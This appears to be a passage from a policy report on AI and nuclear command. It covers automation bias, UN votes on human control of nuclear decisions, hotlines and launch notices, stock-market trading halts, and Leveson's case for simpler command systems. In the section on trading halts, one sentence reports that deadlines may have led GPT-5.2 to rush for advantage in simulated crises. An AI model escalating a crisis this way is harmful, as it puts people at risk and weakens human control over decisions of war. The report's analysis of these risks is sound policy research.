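Cartwright's group thought that keeping forces ready to launch on short notice severely constrains the president. A former Pentagon official argued instead that missiles that can launch immediately give the president the most time to decide. That is true only of missiles that must launch before an attack arrives, not of those on submarines the enemy cannot find.

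Approval also fails when people defer to the machine. Suppose a warning system sends an officer 100 false alarms a year, and the officer catches 99 per cent of those he or she checks. If the officer checks every alarm, one gets through. If the officer accepts one in five without checking, about 21 get through. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later reported that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that operators had been trained to trust the software.

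AI could make either problem better or worse. Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that fast processing could shorten the time for deliberation, but acknowledged that AI might identify threats more accurately (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

### Pledges and votes on human control

On 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain use broader wording, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" and so seems to include the handling of warnings. Neither wording clearly requires a person to approve a rise in alert level. Outsiders would also find it hard to check compliance, because an order looks the same from abroad whether a person or a program issued it.

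The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that Mexico proposed, takes note of both statements. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, notes that all the nuclear weapon states opposed it or abstained, and such resolutions don't bind states.

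Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists eight votes against the resolution in committee a few weeks earlier: Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. Three of these governments voted against a text that cited their own pledges. They may object less to human control than to other states supervising how they run nuclear weapons. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* also describes the resolution as limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

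That divide remained in late 2026. The resolution had put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session. In November, Mexico's foreign minister said the country was promoting an initiative to keep AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, 2026). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference (Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

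Separate talks cover autonomous weapons, which matter for the lower steps of Raushenbakh's table because non-nuclear action comes just before nuclear war. The talks ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the United States and Russia left open whether the rules would be legally binding, according to CNA's report of the same title (2026).

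A pledge to have people approve any rise in alert level would probably weaken the loop more than another pledge about the final decision. Escalation begins with rises in alert level, and officers usually have hours to consider them. The other side still could not verify the pledge, but its safety would not depend on the pledge alone.

### Hotlines, notices and shared data

Most US–Russian agreements that reduce misunderstanding are separate from New START and did not lapse with it.

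| Agreement | What it provides | After February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Direct written messages between the two capitals | Continues |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Immediate notice of nuclear accidents and of unidentified objects on warning systems | Continues |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Rules for warships and aircraft that meet, including a ban on mock attacks | Continues |
| Launch notification, 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches | Continues |
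| New START, 2010 | Inspections, data exchanges and notices about strategic weapons | Expired |

The flow of data under New START had stopped before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said at the time that it would keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement.

A launch notice lets the other side discount an event whose cause it already knows, as with the subtraction discussed earlier. If notices removed half of the 144 alarms a year in Sennott's calculation, two alarms would overlap about once in 29 years instead of once in seven. Notices would probably remove fewer than half, because many false alarms have nothing to do with a real launch. The notice also has to reach the people watching the screens. Norway announced its 1995 research rocket in advance, but the message did not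 reach the Russian radar crew.

Hotlines work only if officials are willing to use them. After India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan complained that India had given no immediate warning, although the two armies have a hotline. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon. A government may stay silent to show anger, or because its officials don't yet know what happened.

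Shared warning data would go further, because each side could see whether the other's sensors had detected the same launch. American and Russian officers monitored warning data together in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, when both governments feared computer faults. They agreed later that year to set up a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened. The centre could have helped them dismiss a false alarm, but an attacker would have good reason to send false data.

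Neither side can learn from these agreements how strongly the other will respond when on high alert, which is the one number a side needs to guarantee stability on its own. New START didn't provide that number either, because it covered the weapons each side had but not the rules for readying them.

In a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the Incidents at Sea agreement. Their other suggestions include marking such systems and keeping them out of certain areas. The approach is promising because it regulates conduct, which an opponent can observe, and lets each side keep its software secret. Two navies might agree, for example, that a drone boat will keep a set distance from foreign ships and never respond to one vessel by calling in more than one other. Such a rule would cap the gain directly.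 But a software update could cause a boat to break the rule without warning, and the other side would find out only from the boat's behaviour at sea.

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading for everyone. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent before 3:25 p.m., and again if it falls 13 per cent before then. A fall of 20 per cent at any hour closes the market for the day. On 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 per cent, just short of the 10 per cent then needed to trigger a halt. Regulators later lowered the first threshold and added pauses for individual shares.

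The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that it had calmed the market without causing harm. However, nobody can observe how prices would have moved without it, and some of the group's members ran the mechanism they were judging.

Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, found more mixed results for pauses in individual shares. Pauses tended to break a price trend and helped traders find a new price. But prices moved more sharply afterwards, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

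An approaching halt can also speed up selling, because anyone who fears being locked in has a reason to sell first. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that a halt rule makes reaching the threshold more likely. Measurements from real markets are less clear. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that share prices in Taiwan sped up strongly towards the upper daily limit but only weakly towards the lower one.

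China had the worst experience with trading halts. From January 2016, a 5 per cent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7 per cent fall ended it for the day. The market reached both limits on the first day and again three days later, each time falling the last two points within minutes of reopening. Regulators then suspended the rule. We can't tell from two similar days whether the magnet effect drove the falls or the market would have fallen anyway, but the narrow gap between the limits gave sellers good reason to hurry.

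Rivals might rush to improve their positions before a planned ceasefire. Deadlines may have led GPT-5.2 to do the same in Payne's simulated crises.

A trading halt works because the exchange can refuse everyone's orders at the same moment. No firm has to trust the others to stop, and none loses by stopping first. If firms withdraw one at a time, they can deepen a fall in prices, as they did in 2010. Rival states have no such authority above them. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but any of its five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, can veto the demand.

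States could agree instead to a mutual freeze, in which each side holds its current alert level for a few hours. Suppose Raushenbakh's two systems freeze at level 3. When they resume, they go on to level 4 if the stray signal is still present and stay at level 3 if it has gone. The freeze gives officials time to find the cause, but somebody still has to lower the alert level.

### Simpler command systems

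In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, an essay for the Nautilus Institute, MIT safety engineer Leveson (2019) argues that nuclear command has avoided disaster mostly through conservative engineering. Bomb designers relied on simple mechanical devices to prevent accidental detonation and avoided software. Leveson recommends removing needless complexity, replacing software with hardware where hardware is easier to verify, and banning AI because nobody can provide enough assurance about it. Better performance by newer AI doesn't by itself answer this objection, which is about what engineers can establish in advance.

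Like Raushenbakh, Leveson is concerned with accidents in which no part fails. In one case, a Navy pilot and the aircraft's software both did what they were supposed to do. During a planned test, the pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software switched to a live missile in a better position.

Leveson developed a method for finding such interactions before they happen. Analysts map who controls what, then ask when each command would be dangerous and how it could be given at that moment. The US Missile Defense Agency applied the method to its interceptor system in 2005. The published account uses a fictional stand-in for the real system and includes an example in which two commands are sent over different channels. If the command to prepare for firing is delayed, it can arrive after the command that cancels it, leaving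 the launch station ready to fire at a friendly target.

Each rival could use this method on its own half of a combined system, but neither could map the whole system, because the other's half is secret. Leveson's remedy for unsafe interactions also requires a controller that enforces limits on all the parts, and rival states have no such controller.

Simplicity doesn't lower the gain either. Raushenbakh's six-step table is about as simple as a command system can be, and two copies of it can still escalate to war. But simplicity does give a government a better chance of knowing how its own system will behave. Two copies of the table have only 49 joint states, whereas two systems with twenty on-off settings each have about a trillion. If a government's system is simple, its engineers can work out the most it will do in response to an alert, so the government can state that limit to a rival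 more credibly.

Leveson doubts that the Pentagon will agree to keep software out of critical functions, and concedes that doing so will not be possible in future. Governments could still keep it out of the steps that automatically raise alert levels, where a mistake is most likely to draw a response from the other side.
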